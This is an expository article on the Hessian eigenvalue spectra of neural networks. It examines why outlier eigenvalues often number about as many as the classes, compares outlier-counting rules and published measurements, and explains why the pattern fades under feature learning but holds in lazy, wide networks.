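# Hessian Outlier Eigenvalues That Match the Number of Classes, and Their Disappearance Under Feature Learning

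## The Hessian of a training loss and what its eigenvalues measure

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters to lower a score called the training loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss with respect to the parameters, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions around the current parameters. Usually nearly all of the eigenvalues are close to zero and a few are much larger. A network that distinguishes C classes often has C large eigenvalues, an observation that Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, credits to Levent Sagun and collaborators. The pattern has exceptions. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, found ten large eigenvalues in a ten-class network whose internal representations barely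 changed during training, but no such distinct group late in training in a network whose representations changed a great deal.

### The loss and its second derivatives

Take n training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label that names one of C classes. The network is a function $f(x,\theta)$ of the input and of a parameter vector $\theta$ with P entries. Its output $z = f(x,\theta)$ is a list of C raw scores, one per class, called logits. Write the label as a "one-hot" vector $y_i$, with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. The training loss is the average of a per-example penalty $\ell$:

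$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i,\theta),\, y_i\big).$$

Two penalties are common in this literature. Squared error, $\ell = \tfrac12\|z-y\|^2$, is smallest when the logits $z$ equal the one-hot vector $y$. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, is $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the correct class and the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, turns the logits into probabilities.

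The Hessian H has the entry $\partial^2 L/\partial\theta_a\partial\theta_b$ in row a and column b, so it is a symmetric P × P matrix. To see what it measures, move the parameters a small distance $\varepsilon$ along a unit vector v. With g for the gradient, the loss becomes approximately

$$L(\theta+\varepsilon v) \approx L(\theta) + \varepsilon\, g^\top v + \tfrac12\varepsilon^2\, v^\top H v,$$

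and $v^\top H v$ is the curvature along v. An eigenvector q satisfies $Hq = \lambda q$, so the curvature along it is just the eigenvalue $\lambda$. A symmetric matrix has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and in coordinates aligned with them the quadratic approximation falls apart into P separate parabolas, one per eigenvalue. A large positive eigenvalue means a steep, narrow valley in that direction. An eigenvalue near zero means that the loss is almost flat or slopes at a constant rate, and a negative one means that it bends downward.

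The spectrum is the full set of eigenvalues. Papyan defines two parts of it by how they look in a histogram. The bulk is a collection of eigenvalues that seems to follow a continuous distribution, and outliers are eigenvalues that are each isolated from the others. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

### Why the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate

Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, repeats the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A loss with two parameters is enough to show what the sharpness does to it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use a quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1, which one can write as

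$$L(a,b) = \tfrac12\,(20a^2 + b^2).$$

The gradient is (20a, b), so each step multiplies a by $1-20\eta$ and b by $1-\eta$. At $\eta = 0.09$ the two factors are −0.8 and 0.91. The first coordinate flips sign at every step but shrinks, and from a = b = 1 the loss falls from 10.5 to about 0.19 in ten steps. At $\eta = 0.11$ the factors are −1.2 and 0.89. Here b still converges, but a overshoots zero by more at each step, and the loss rises to about 383 in ten steps. In general, a direction with positive curvature $\lambda$ shrinks only if $|1-\eta\lambda| < 1$, that is, if $\lambda < 2/\eta$. One eigenvalue above $2/\eta$ is enough to make gradient descent diverge, whatever the other eigenvalues are. A learning rate small enough for the steepest direction makes progress slow along the flat ones.

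A network's loss is not quadratic, so the limit applies only to the local approximation, but it still has a strong effect on real training. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the whole training set at once and tracked the sharpness. It tended to rise until it reached $2/\eta$, which they call progressive sharpening. In one run, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units learned from 5,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, at a learning rate of 0.01. When the sharpness reached $2/\eta = 200$, the parameters began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The loss then kept falling, though unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or just above $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues call this state the edge of stability.

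The sharpness of a trained network therefore depends partly on the learning rate. When Cohen and colleagues trained a larger VGG image network with steps so small that the $2/\eta$ limit never took effect, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. When training uses small random batches of data, the sharpness does not settle at $2/\eta$, and smaller batches generally leave it lower.

### Splitting the Hessian into two terms

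Two things can bend a training loss: the penalty $\ell$ is a curved function of the logits, and the logits are curved functions of the parameters. The chain rule separates them. Write $f_k$ for the k-th logit. The first derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_a} = \frac1n\sum_i\sum_k \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial f_k(x_i,\theta)}{\partial\theta_a}.$$

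Each summand is a product, so differentiating once more with respect to $\theta_b$ gives two pieces. If the new derivative acts on $\partial\ell_i/\partial z_k$, it yields second derivatives of the penalty times a further first derivative of the network. If it acts on $\partial f_k/\partial\theta_a$, it yields second derivatives of the network, weighted by $\partial\ell_i/\partial z_k$. Collected into matrices, this is

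$$H = G + R,\qquad G = \frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top A_i J_i,\qquad R = \frac1n\sum_i\sum_k r_{ik}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_k(x_i,\theta).$$

Here $J_i$ is the C × P matrix whose rows are the gradients of the C logits on example i, and $A_i$ is the C × C matrix of second derivatives of the penalty with respect to the logits. The residuals $r_{ik}$ are the entries of $z-y$ for squared error and $p-y$ for cross-entropy. G is the Gauss-Newton term, named after the Gauss-Newton method for least-squares problems, which uses it in place of the full Hessian. R is the residual term. *Error whitening* (Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same decomposition to explain why optimisers built on G alone often beat Newton's method, which uses all of H.

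For squared error $A_i$ is the identity matrix and drops out. For cross-entropy it is

$$A_i = \mathrm{diag}(p_i) - p_i p_i^\top,$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(p_i)$ has the predicted probabilities on its diagonal. For any vector v of C numbers, $v^\top A_i v = \sum_k p_k v_k^2 - (\sum_k p_k v_k)^2$, which is the variance of those numbers under the network's own predicted probabilities. A variance is never negative, and since softmax probabilities are all positive, this one is zero only if every entry of v is the same. So $A_i$ has rank C−1. The missing direction has a plain meaning: adding one constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities, and hence the loss, unchanged. The size of $A_i$ depends on confidence. If the network spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, $A_i$ has the eigenvalue 0.1 nine times and 0 once. If it puts probability $1-\varepsilon$ on the correct class,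 no eigenvalue exceeds $2\varepsilon$, a bound that Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, use in their analysis of loss spikes.

Neither version of $A_i$ has negative eigenvalues, and so neither does G. Any direction in which the loss bends downward owes that to R.

The residual term R is small in two situations. If a network trained with squared error fits its data exactly, every $r_{ik}$ is zero and H equals G. R is also small, whatever the errors, if the logits are nearly linear functions of the parameters, because the second derivatives $\nabla^2_\theta f_k$ then nearly vanish. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that very wide networks can be in this state throughout training.

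Cross-entropy is harder to analyze when predictions are confident, because $A_i$ vanishes along with the errors as the predictions approach the labels. Tang and colleagues prove that if the first and second derivatives of the logits stay bounded, G and R both shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so the entire Hessian goes to zero. This does not guarantee that R is small compared with G. The reason to neglect R in this case is empirical. Cohen and colleagues computed the top eigenvalues of H and G throughout cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10 and found that they stayed very close. Both dropped late in training, while the top eigenvalue of $\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top J_i$, which leaves out $A_i$, kept rising. Their measurement covers only the top of the spectrum, so it does not justify ignoring R among the small eigenvalues of the bulk.

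### The tangent kernel

G has P rows and columns, but its nonzero eigenvalues come from a matrix that can be far smaller. Stack the n matrices $J_i$ into one tall matrix J with nC rows and P columns. The tangent kernel (in full, the neural tangent kernel) is

$$K = JJ^\top,$$

an nC × nC matrix with one row for each pair of a training example and a logit. Each entry is the inner product of two output gradients. It measures how much logit l on example j moves when a small gradient step pushes up logit k on example i.

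For squared error, $G = \frac1n J^\top J$, and its nonzero eigenvalues are those of $K/n$, where $K = JJ^\top$. To prove this, suppose $JJ^\top u = \mu u$ with $u \neq 0$ and $\mu \neq 0$. Multiplying on the left by $J^\top$ gives $J^\top J(J^\top u) = \mu (J^\top u)$. The vector $J^\top u$ is nonzero because $J(J^\top u) = \mu u \neq 0$, so it is an eigenvector of $J^\top J$ with the same eigenvalue. Exchanging $J$ and $J^\top$ proves the other direction.

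With 512 examples and ten classes, G therefore has at most 5,120 nonzero eigenvalues, even if the network has ten million parameters. The large eigenvalues of G depend on how strongly the output gradients of different examples and classes overlap, and the standard argument for C outliers in near-linear networks starts from this overlap. For cross-entropy, the nonzero eigenvalues of G match those of $A^{1/2}KA^{1/2}/n$ instead, where A is the block-diagonal matrix of all the $A_i$. This matrix has rank at most n(C−1). *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, a 2022 paper on computing these kernels, points out that the Hessian H and K have the same eigenvalues (for a loss without the factor 1/n) when the squared error is zero, and that their spectra otherwise differ because H then also includes R.

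The kernel also determines how fast a network learns. Under squared error and very small steps, the error vector $z-y$ changes at the rate $-\frac1n K(z-y)$. As long as K stays fixed, the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ decays like $e^{-\mu t/n}$. The directions of greatest curvature in the loss thus correspond to the output patterns that the network learns first.

### Lazy training and feature learning

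Whether K does stay fixed depends on how far the parameters travel. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, compared a model with its linearisation around the initial parameters $\theta_0$,

$$\bar f(x,\theta) = f(x,\theta_0) + J(x,\theta_0)(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The two always train alike for the first few steps. Lazy training is the case in which they stay close until training stops. The parameters then hardly move, the output gradients keep their initial values, and the tangent kernel is constant. For squared error so is G. Chizat and colleagues give a condition that is sufficient for this:

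$$\|f(\theta_0)-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2 f(\theta_0)\|}{\|Df(\theta_0)\|^2} \ll 1,$$

where f(θ₀) stands for the outputs on all the training data and Df and D²f for their first and second derivatives. The outputs must be able to reach their targets before the slopes have had time to change. Now multiply the model's output by a large constant $\alpha$. The numerator gains one factor of $\alpha$ from the second derivative and the denominator gains two, so, provided the output starts near zero, the whole expression shrinks like $1/\alpha$. Laziness is therefore a matter of scale, and great width is only one way to produce the right scale. It is also a poor description of practical networks. In the same paper the accuracy of standard convolutional networks for images fell as the authors pushed them into the lazy regime.

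The opposite case is the feature-learning, or rich, regime. Here the parameters move far enough to change what the hidden layers compute, so the tangent kernel changes along with them. Atanasov and colleagues move between the two regimes by replacing the network's output with

$$\tilde f(x,\theta) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\big[f(x,\theta) - f(x,\theta_0)\big].$$

Subtracting a frozen copy of the initial network makes the output exactly zero at the start. The richness $\gamma$ divides where Chizat's $\alpha$ multiplies, so small $\gamma$ gives lazy training and large $\gamma$ gives feature learning.

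A toy network from the same paper shows the mechanism. It has one weight w, used L times in succession, so $f = w^L$. It starts from w = 1 with a target of 1 for $\tilde f$, which it reaches when $w = (1+\gamma)^{1/L}$. With L = 3, the weight must grow to 1.0033 in the lazy case ($\gamma = 0.01$) and to about 10 in the rich case ($\gamma = 1000$). The tangent kernel for L = 3 is proportional to $w^4$, so it grows by about 1.3 percent in the lazy case and ten-thousandfold in the rich one.

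Changing $\gamma$ also rescales the Hessian. G contains two first derivatives of $\tilde f$ and so carries a factor of $1/\gamma^2$, whereas R contains a single second derivative and carries only $1/\gamma$. At small $\gamma$ the Gauss-Newton term dominates, so by the $2/\eta$ limit the largest usable learning rate must shrink like $\gamma^2$, as Atanasov and colleagues found under squared error. Raw eigenvalue sizes are therefore risky to compare between networks with different $\gamma$. It is safer to compare the shape of each spectrum, especially whether a gap separates a few eigenvalues from the rest.

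### Computing eigenvalues without the matrix

For ten million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁴ entries, which would take about 400 terabytes in single precision, so nobody stores it in full. One can instead compute its product with a given vector $v$. Since $v$ is constant, $Hv$ is the gradient of the number $g^\top v$. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) report in *PyHessian*, the software that Atanasov and colleagues used, that this takes as much compute as one ordinary backpropagation. One can also approximate $Hv$ by computing the gradient at $\theta+\varepsilon v$ and at $\theta-\varepsilon v$ and dividing the difference by $2\varepsilon$.

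Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by H and rescales it. The component along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value outgrows the others, and repeating the process with that component removed gives the next eigenvector. The Lanczos algorithm gets more information from the same matrix-vector products. It builds a sequence of perpendicular vectors and, after m steps, a small m × m matrix whose largest and smallest eigenvalues approximate those of H. Running Lanczos from a few random starting vectors and averaging the results gives an estimate of the whole histogram, including the bulk. This procedure is called stochastic Lanczos quadrature, and *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) explains it for machine-learning readers.

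*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) applied the quadrature to language models with up to 100 billion parameters, computing each Hessian-vector product from the difference of two gradients. The paper also describes how rounding errors gradually make the Lanczos vectors lose orthogonality. The algorithm then returns spurious "ghost" copies of eigenvalues it has already found, which can inflate a count of outliers. The usual remedy is to re-orthogonalize the vectors during the run, which takes extra computation and memory.

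## How outliers are counted, and how well the count matches the classes

Papyan's definition of an outlier leaves open how isolated an eigenvalue must be. Counting takes a rule. Sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, and choose the number m at which the outliers end and the bulk begins. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, compared three ways of choosing it:

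- The gap rule takes the m with the largest difference $\lambda_m - \lambda_{m+1}$.
- The ratio rule takes the m with the largest quotient $\lambda_m/\lambda_{m+1}$.
- The elbow rule plots the sorted eigenvalues against their rank, looks for the point where the curve flattens, and counts everything above that level.

The rules can disagree badly. For an invented spectrum of 10, 5, 3, 2.5, 2, 0.1, 0.08 and 0.001, the gap rule gives one outlier because the largest drop is from 10 to 5. The ratio rule gives seven because 0.08 is 80 times 0.001, although both numbers are tiny. Most people looking at a plot would count five. The gap rule tends to stop too early when the top eigenvalues are far apart, and the ratio rule depends heavily on the eigenvalues near zero. Finding an elbow takes judgement, and a cutoff that suits one network may not suit another whose Hessian has a different scale. The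 gap and ratio rules also return a number for every spectrum, even one with no separate group, such as the spectrum Atanasov and colleagues found late in the training of their feature-learning network.

### Small networks, 2016 and 2017

The link between outliers and classes came from experiments on networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) began with networks with one hidden layer and 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Extra hidden units mostly added eigenvalues near zero. They then trained networks with two hidden layers on a simpler problem, telling apart points in the plane from two Gaussian clusters centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). After training, two eigenvalues were separate from the rest. This held for five network sizes from 18 to 434 parameters, under both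 squared error and cross-entropy.

They retrained one system from more than 5,000 random starting points to see how much the top eigenvalue varies by chance. When they widened the clusters until they overlapped, the top two eigenvalues grew by more than this variation. They concluded that the outliers depend on the data and the bulk on the size of the network. However, the experiment is weak evidence that the number of outliers matches the number of classes, because there were two clusters, two outputs and two input dimensions as well as two classes.

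In 2017 Sagun and colleagues varied the number of classes, k. They reasoned that if the examples of each class lie close together, their output gradients will nearly coincide, so the Gauss-Newton term G should have about k sizeable eigenvalues. The inputs came from k Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, with k = 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50. The network had two hidden layers of 30 units and a k-way softmax output, for a total of 4,022 to 5,510 parameters, depending on k. After training ReLU networks with stochastic gradient descent, they plotted the sorted Hessian eigenvalues and reported that exactly k lay above the visible gap.

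The results in their appendix are less tidy. They cover gradient descent on the whole training set (GD) and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), ReLU units and S-shaped tanh units, and one series in which the clusters have ten times the covariance. Each cell below gives the counts from the gap, ratio and elbow rules, in that order.

| k | GD, tanh | GD, ReLU | SGD, ReLU | SGD, ReLU, wider clusters |
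|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 / 3 / – | 3 / 4 / 2 | 3 / 4 / 2 | 2 / 4 / 2 |
| 5 | 2 / 17 / – | 6 / 7 / 5 | 6 / 7 / 7 | 5 / 6 / 5 |
| 10 | 2 / 4 / – | 11 / 12 / 10 | 2 / 14 / 15 | 2 / 11 / 9 |
| 20 | 3 / 4 / – | 4 / 21 / 21 | 2 / 3 / 21 | 20 / 21 / 19 |
| 50 | no run | 50 / 51 / 49 | 50 / 51 / 49 | 50 / 51 / 49 |

No rule recovers the cluster count k for all five values in any series. The elbow rule comes closest, with a count within one of k in 13 of the 15 ReLU runs and exactly k in six. The gap rule is within one of k in 12 of all 19 runs. The ratio rule is within one in eight and never exact. For 20 clusters and ordinary SGD, the three rules give counts of 2, 3 and 21. The tanh networks have no elbow count, and the other two rules are far from k for these networks when there are more than two clusters.

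In eight of the 15 ReLU runs, the elbow, gap and ratio rules give three consecutive counts, such as 10, 11 and 12. The rules may really stop at neighbouring eigenvalues, or the code may number the eigenvalues differently for each rule. Either way, the table supports a count of about k but is not precise enough to distinguish k from k−1.

Each cluster was its own class and each class had its own output, so the numbers of clusters, classes and outputs rose together. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the number of clusters in the data or the number of network outputs determines the number of outliers. Separating the two would require a run with more clusters than outputs, or the reverse.

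Sagun and colleagues also varied network width and batch size separately. With 1,000 MNIST images, the large eigenvalues kept the same profile across hidden layer sizes of 10, 30, 50 and 70 units. In a small convolutional network, raising the batch size from 10 to 512 made the outliers larger but did not change their number.

### Networks with millions of parameters, 2018 to 2020

Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, looked for the same pattern in two image networks, VGG11 (28 million parameters) and ResNet18. Papyan trained each network with cross-entropy for 200 or 350 passes through the data, trying 100 initial learning rates for each combination of network and dataset and keeping the one with the best final test error. The spectra again showed a bulk and a few outliers, and Papyan judged the number of outliers to be "arguably" the number of classes.

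Papyan's method took the expected number of outliers as an input. It first extracted the top C eigenvalues with a version of power iteration, where C is the number of classes, and then ran the Lanczos algorithm on the remainder. If there were more than C outliers, the extras would appear beyond the edge of the remaining spectrum, and if there were fewer, some of the C extracted values would sit at the bulk, though readers have to judge this by eye. As a check, Papyan also ran Lanczos alone on a ResNet18 trained on 136 MNIST images per class, and the isolated peaks in that spectrum lined up with the extracted values.

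How easily the outliers can be counted also depends on the stage of training. Papyan computed G and the residual term R separately and found outliers in G but none in R. For VGG11 on CIFAR-10, G grew early in training, peaked at about the point where the training error stopped falling quickly, and then shrank until it was negligible beside R. This is consistent with the cross-entropy factor $A_i$ vanishing as predictions become confident. Outliers that are clear at the peak can therefore be hard to count by the end of training.

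*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* tracked the full Hessian spectrum of image networks during training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at initialization, but for a ResNet-32 they were gone after 400 steps, less than one percent of the run. From then on, more than 99.99 percent of the eigenvalues stayed close to zero. When the learning rate dropped at step 40,000, the large eigenvalues shrank markedly and stayed smaller.

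Whether outliers appeared depended on batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations using the mean and variance of the current batch. The team removed this layer from networks that had it and added it to networks that didn't. In a ResNet-32 and a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the largest eigenvalues were far from the bulk without normalization and much closer to it with normalization. When the team kept the layer but computed its mean and variance from the full dataset instead of the batch, strong outliers returned and training slowed, although the largest eigenvalue was about the same size as before.

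To compare these networks, they used the ratio $\zeta = \lambda_1/\lambda_C$, which does not change when the Hessian is rescaled. They reasoned that with C−1 outliers, $\lambda_C$ is part of the bulk and $\zeta$ must be large. But a single huge eigenvalue also makes $\zeta$ large, and C outliers of similar size would make it close to 1. So $\zeta$ measures how far the top eigenvalue stands out, but it cannot confirm the number of outliers.

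The effect of normalization is also hard to reconcile with Papyan's spectra. For the 2018 measurements, Papyan replaced VGG11's dropout layers with batch normalization and still found about C outliers. The two sets of results are compatible if normalization shrinks the outliers without always merging them with the bulk. The visible count would then depend on how finely a plot resolves the region near the bulk's edge.

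### Measurements from 2026

*Hessian Surgery* (Vigna and Bontemps, 2026) still uses the pattern as a working assumption. Its method adjusts a trained network's weights along the outlier eigenvectors to raise accuracy on the weakest classes, so it depends on knowing how many such eigenvectors there are. Vigna and Bontemps took a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy to 84.9 percent test accuracy. Its leading eigenvalues were 828.6, 577.8, 310.7, 243.5, 153.2, 112.5, 58.9 and 20.5. The ninth was about zero and the tenth was −1.1. Even the eighth was about 1,500 times the median bulk eigenvalue of 0.0134.

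Eight eigenvalues are clearly outliers here. The ratio rule, applied to the positive eigenvalues, also gives eight, but the gap rule gives two because the largest drop, from 577.8 to 310.7, comes after the second eigenvalue. Vigna and Bontemps call the ninth borderline and interpret the spectrum as having C−1 = 9 outliers. But by their account of the theory, nine eigenvalues should be large and a tenth should be smaller, which is one more than the measured spectrum shows.

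Little can be concluded from the missing eigenvalue, because the list comes from a single Lanczos run of ten steps on 128 images, roughly 13 per class. Ten steps yield at most ten eigenvalue estimates, so the run could not have found an eleventh outlier. The estimates lower in the list are also usually the last to become accurate. In another run the top eigenvalue was about 556 instead of 828.6. The nine-dimensional space of leading eigenvectors also differed by an average angle of 24 degrees between estimates from 128 and 512 images. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the two authors took the number 99 from theory instead of counting outliers, and they worked with 45 directions.

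*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) returns to the Gaussian clusters and avoids sampling noise by analysing the loss averaged over the entire input distribution instead of a finite sample. The method starts from a nearby, perfectly symmetric version of the problem, where symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be exactly equal. Moving back to the original problem breaks the symmetry and splits the equal eigenvalues into separate ones.

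For 15 clusters with random centres, one eigenvalue of multiplicity 14 splits into 14 isolated outliers, which is k−1. In the two-cluster problem of 2016, the Hessian of the trained 18-parameter network has 12 eigenvalues that are exactly zero and six that are not. Two of those six are outliers, so the count is k rather than k−1. The 18-parameter network has bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), which the 15-cluster network lacks. Small choices of architecture can therefore change the exact count by one.

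Arjevani also analyses a regression task relevant to the 2017 design. The inputs come from one Gaussian cluster in d dimensions, and the network learns to output a single number, the sum of the positive parts of the input's coordinates. The task has no classes, yet the number of outliers grows in proportion to d. So neither the number of outputs nor the number of clusters determines the count in general. In this task, the count follows the number of terms in the function the network has to learn.

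### C−1, C and C squared

The reported counts come from different settings, which the next table sets side by side.

| Reported count | Source | Loss | Network and data | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (two of two) | Sagun and colleagues, 2016 | cross-entropy and squared error | up to 434 parameters, two clusters | end of training |
| C, often give or take one | Sagun and colleagues, 2017 | cross-entropy | about 5,000 parameters, 2 to 50 clusters | end of training |
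| "arguably" C | Papyan, 2018 | cross-entropy | VGG11, image datasets | end of training |
| C−1 | Arjevani, 2026 | cross-entropy | three-layer network, 15 clusters | exact minimum |
| eight, read as C−1 | Vigna and Bontemps, 2026 | cross-entropy | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | end of fine-tuning |
| about C² more, besides the C | Papyan, 2020 | cross-entropy | G of VGG11, 136 CIFAR-10 images per class | late in training |

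Experiments with cross-entropy have found both C−1 and C outliers. Softmax leaves $A_i$ one rank short under cross-entropy, which might suggest C−1 outliers there and C under squared error. But this limit applies to each example separately, and G averages over many examples whose contributions can point in different directions, so G need not have C−1 outliers.

Reported counts differ partly because writers count differently. Papyan's general pattern has one very large outlier followed by C−1 smaller ones, so a writer who sets the top eigenvalue aside will report C−1 outliers for a spectrum that another describes as having C. Papyan traces these groups to averages of the gradients over each class. Vigna and Bontemps cite that account but place the separate eigenvalue at the bottom of the group, while Papyan places it at the top. Citations of the 2016 and 2017 work are also inconsistent. *An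 Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* gives that work's finding as roughly the number of classes minus one in one passage and roughly the number of classes in another.

Papyan found a third group of eigenvalues by plotting the spectrum of the logarithm of G, because the ordinary spectrum does not show the group clearly. In the general pattern, the group has C(C−1) eigenvalues, where C is the number of classes, which gives 90 for ten classes. In the plots, Papyan assigns C²−2C eigenvalues to it, or 80, and the other ten are too small to appear. The schematic pattern places the group between the C outliers and the bulk, but in the measured spectrum of VGG11 it lay on the other side of the main bulk, among smaller eigenvalues. More training moved the group away from the bulk, and more examples per class made the group and the bulk merge.

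Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derive a quadratic bound on the count algebraically for linear networks with squared-error loss. They assume that the inputs are whitened (rescaled so that they vary equally in every direction) and that consecutive layers share the same singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions. Each eigenvalue of G then belongs to a pair (i, j), and for two layers it is proportional to $\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2$. They conclude that the number of nonzero eigenvalues is at most the square of the narrowest layer's width, which is C² when the output layer is the narrowest.

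That bound is too low. Consider a network with two whitened inputs, one hidden unit and one output, where each layer's weights have length w. The eigenvalues of G are 2w², w² and 0, so two are nonzero, but the bound allows only one. The bound leaves out input directions that the first layer maps to zero, which still produce a nonzero eigenvalue through the second layer.

The pair formula still predicts the sizes of the eigenvalues. If the classes are equally common and the network fits every label, the C nonzero singular values are equal. All C² pairs of them then give the same eigenvalue, which in a network of L layers is L times as large as any other. With ten classes, the 100 largest eigenvalues are therefore equal, and no group of ten is separate from the rest. Singh and colleagues did not test this count, since their comparisons on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and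 CIFAR-10 stop at the top ten eigenvalues. When they replaced the whitened inputs with raw ones, their predictions for the sharpness failed.

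## Why a near-linear network has one outlier per output

The counts reported so far come mostly from trained networks, where the influence of the data, the labels and the architecture is hard to separate. A lazy network, whose tangent kernel stays fixed during training, is simpler. If it is also wide, about C outliers follow from four steps, none of which mentions the labels:

1. The Gauss-Newton term G dominates the Hessian, so the large eigenvalues of H are those of G.
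2. The tangent kernel K, which has a row for every pair of example and output, consists of one n × n matrix repeated C times, once per output. Call this matrix $K_1$.
3. Most entries of $K_1$ are positive, which gives it one dominant eigenvector that is nearly constant across the training examples.
4. Each output contributes one copy of the dominant eigenvalue, so the Hessian has C equal large eigenvalues.

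### Why the residual term adds no outliers

In the lazy networks of Atanasov and colleagues, G dominates because it scales as $1/\gamma^2$ and the residual term R only as $1/\gamma$.

Great width has a similar effect. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019), in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training*, analysed fully connected networks whose hidden layers grow infinitely wide while the number of examples stays fixed. They proved that the product GR tends to zero. In that limit, each matrix has curvature only in directions where the other has none, so the nonzero eigenvalues of H are those of G together with those of R. They also proved that the trace of $R^k$ vanishes for every $k \geq 3$. The trace of $R^4$ is the sum of the fourth powers of R's eigenvalues, so each eigenvalue must vanish too. R can still have a sizeable trace, but only spread over a huge number of tiny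 eigenvalues, and this trace also vanishes as the network fits its data.

Jacot and colleagues checked the prediction on networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 units, using squared error and 256 MNIST images shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. The average traces of H, H², H³ and H⁴ over 250 runs matched the theory, and R affected only the first two, early in training.

The result depends on how the output scales with width. If one divides the output by the square root of the width w and multiplies the learning rate by w, the tangent kernel changes during training, and R grows by a factor of $\sqrt{w}$ relative to G. Jacot and colleagues calculated that R then dominates the first two traces at initialization, so their argument for ignoring R does not apply to feature learning.

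### One kernel for every output

The kernel repeats because of the structure of the last layer, where logit k is $f_k = \sum_j W_{kj} h_j$. Here $h_1,\dots,h_M$ are the activations of the last hidden layer, and the weights $W_{kj}$ start as independent random numbers with mean zero. Each logit has its own row of W, so the gradients of two different logits with respect to W are nonzero in different entries, and their inner product is zero. For a single logit on two inputs x and x′, the inner product is $\sum_j h_j(x)h_j(x')$, which is the same for every k.

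The logits share the parameters of the earlier layers. For those parameters, the inner product of the gradients of logits k and l is a sum over pairs of hidden units, with terms that contain $W_{kj}W_{lj'}$. If k = l, the sum includes the squares $W_{kj}^2$, which are positive and add up to a stable value. If k ≠ l, the products have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a sum roughly $1/\sqrt{M}$ times as large as the k = l sum.

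In the infinite-width limit, the overlap between different outputs vanishes and K becomes block-diagonal, with the same block $K_1$ for each output. If u is an eigenvector of $K_1$, placing it in any output's block and zeros everywhere else gives an eigenvector of K with the same eigenvalue. Every eigenvalue of $K_1$ therefore appears C times in K.

This argument requires a wide network. A narrow network with a tiny $\gamma$ also trains lazily, but the gradients of its outputs can overlap substantially, and then the eigenvalues need not come in groups of C.

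### Why the kernel has one large eigenvalue

Let $\bar m$ be the average of all n² entries of $K_1$. Since each entry is an inner product of gradients of one logit, $\bar m$ equals the squared length of that logit's average gradient over the training set. For the constant unit vector $u = (1,\dots,1)/\sqrt n$,

$$\tfrac1n\,u^\top K_1 u = \bar m.$$

The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix $A$ is the maximum of $v^\top A v$ over all unit vectors $v$, so the largest eigenvalue of $K_1/n$ is at least $\bar m$. The $n$ eigenvalues of $K_1/n$ add up to the average diagonal entry of $K_1$. If a typical off-diagonal entry is half as large as a typical diagonal one, the largest eigenvalue makes up at least half of this total, and the other $n-1$ eigenvalues add up to the rest.

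The off-diagonal entries tend to be positive because, in ordinary networks, the gradients for different inputs share a component. A bias in the output layer has derivative 1 for every input, so it adds the same positive amount to every entry. ReLU activations are never negative, so the activation vectors of two inputs cannot have a negative inner product. In a wide layer of ReLU units with random Gaussian weights, two perpendicular inputs of equal length give activation vectors whose inner product is $1/\pi$, or about 32 percent, of either vector's squared length. This follows because a ReLU applied to a standard Gaussian variable has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and mean square 1/2. With tanh units, the inner product would be zero because positive and negative values cancel on average.

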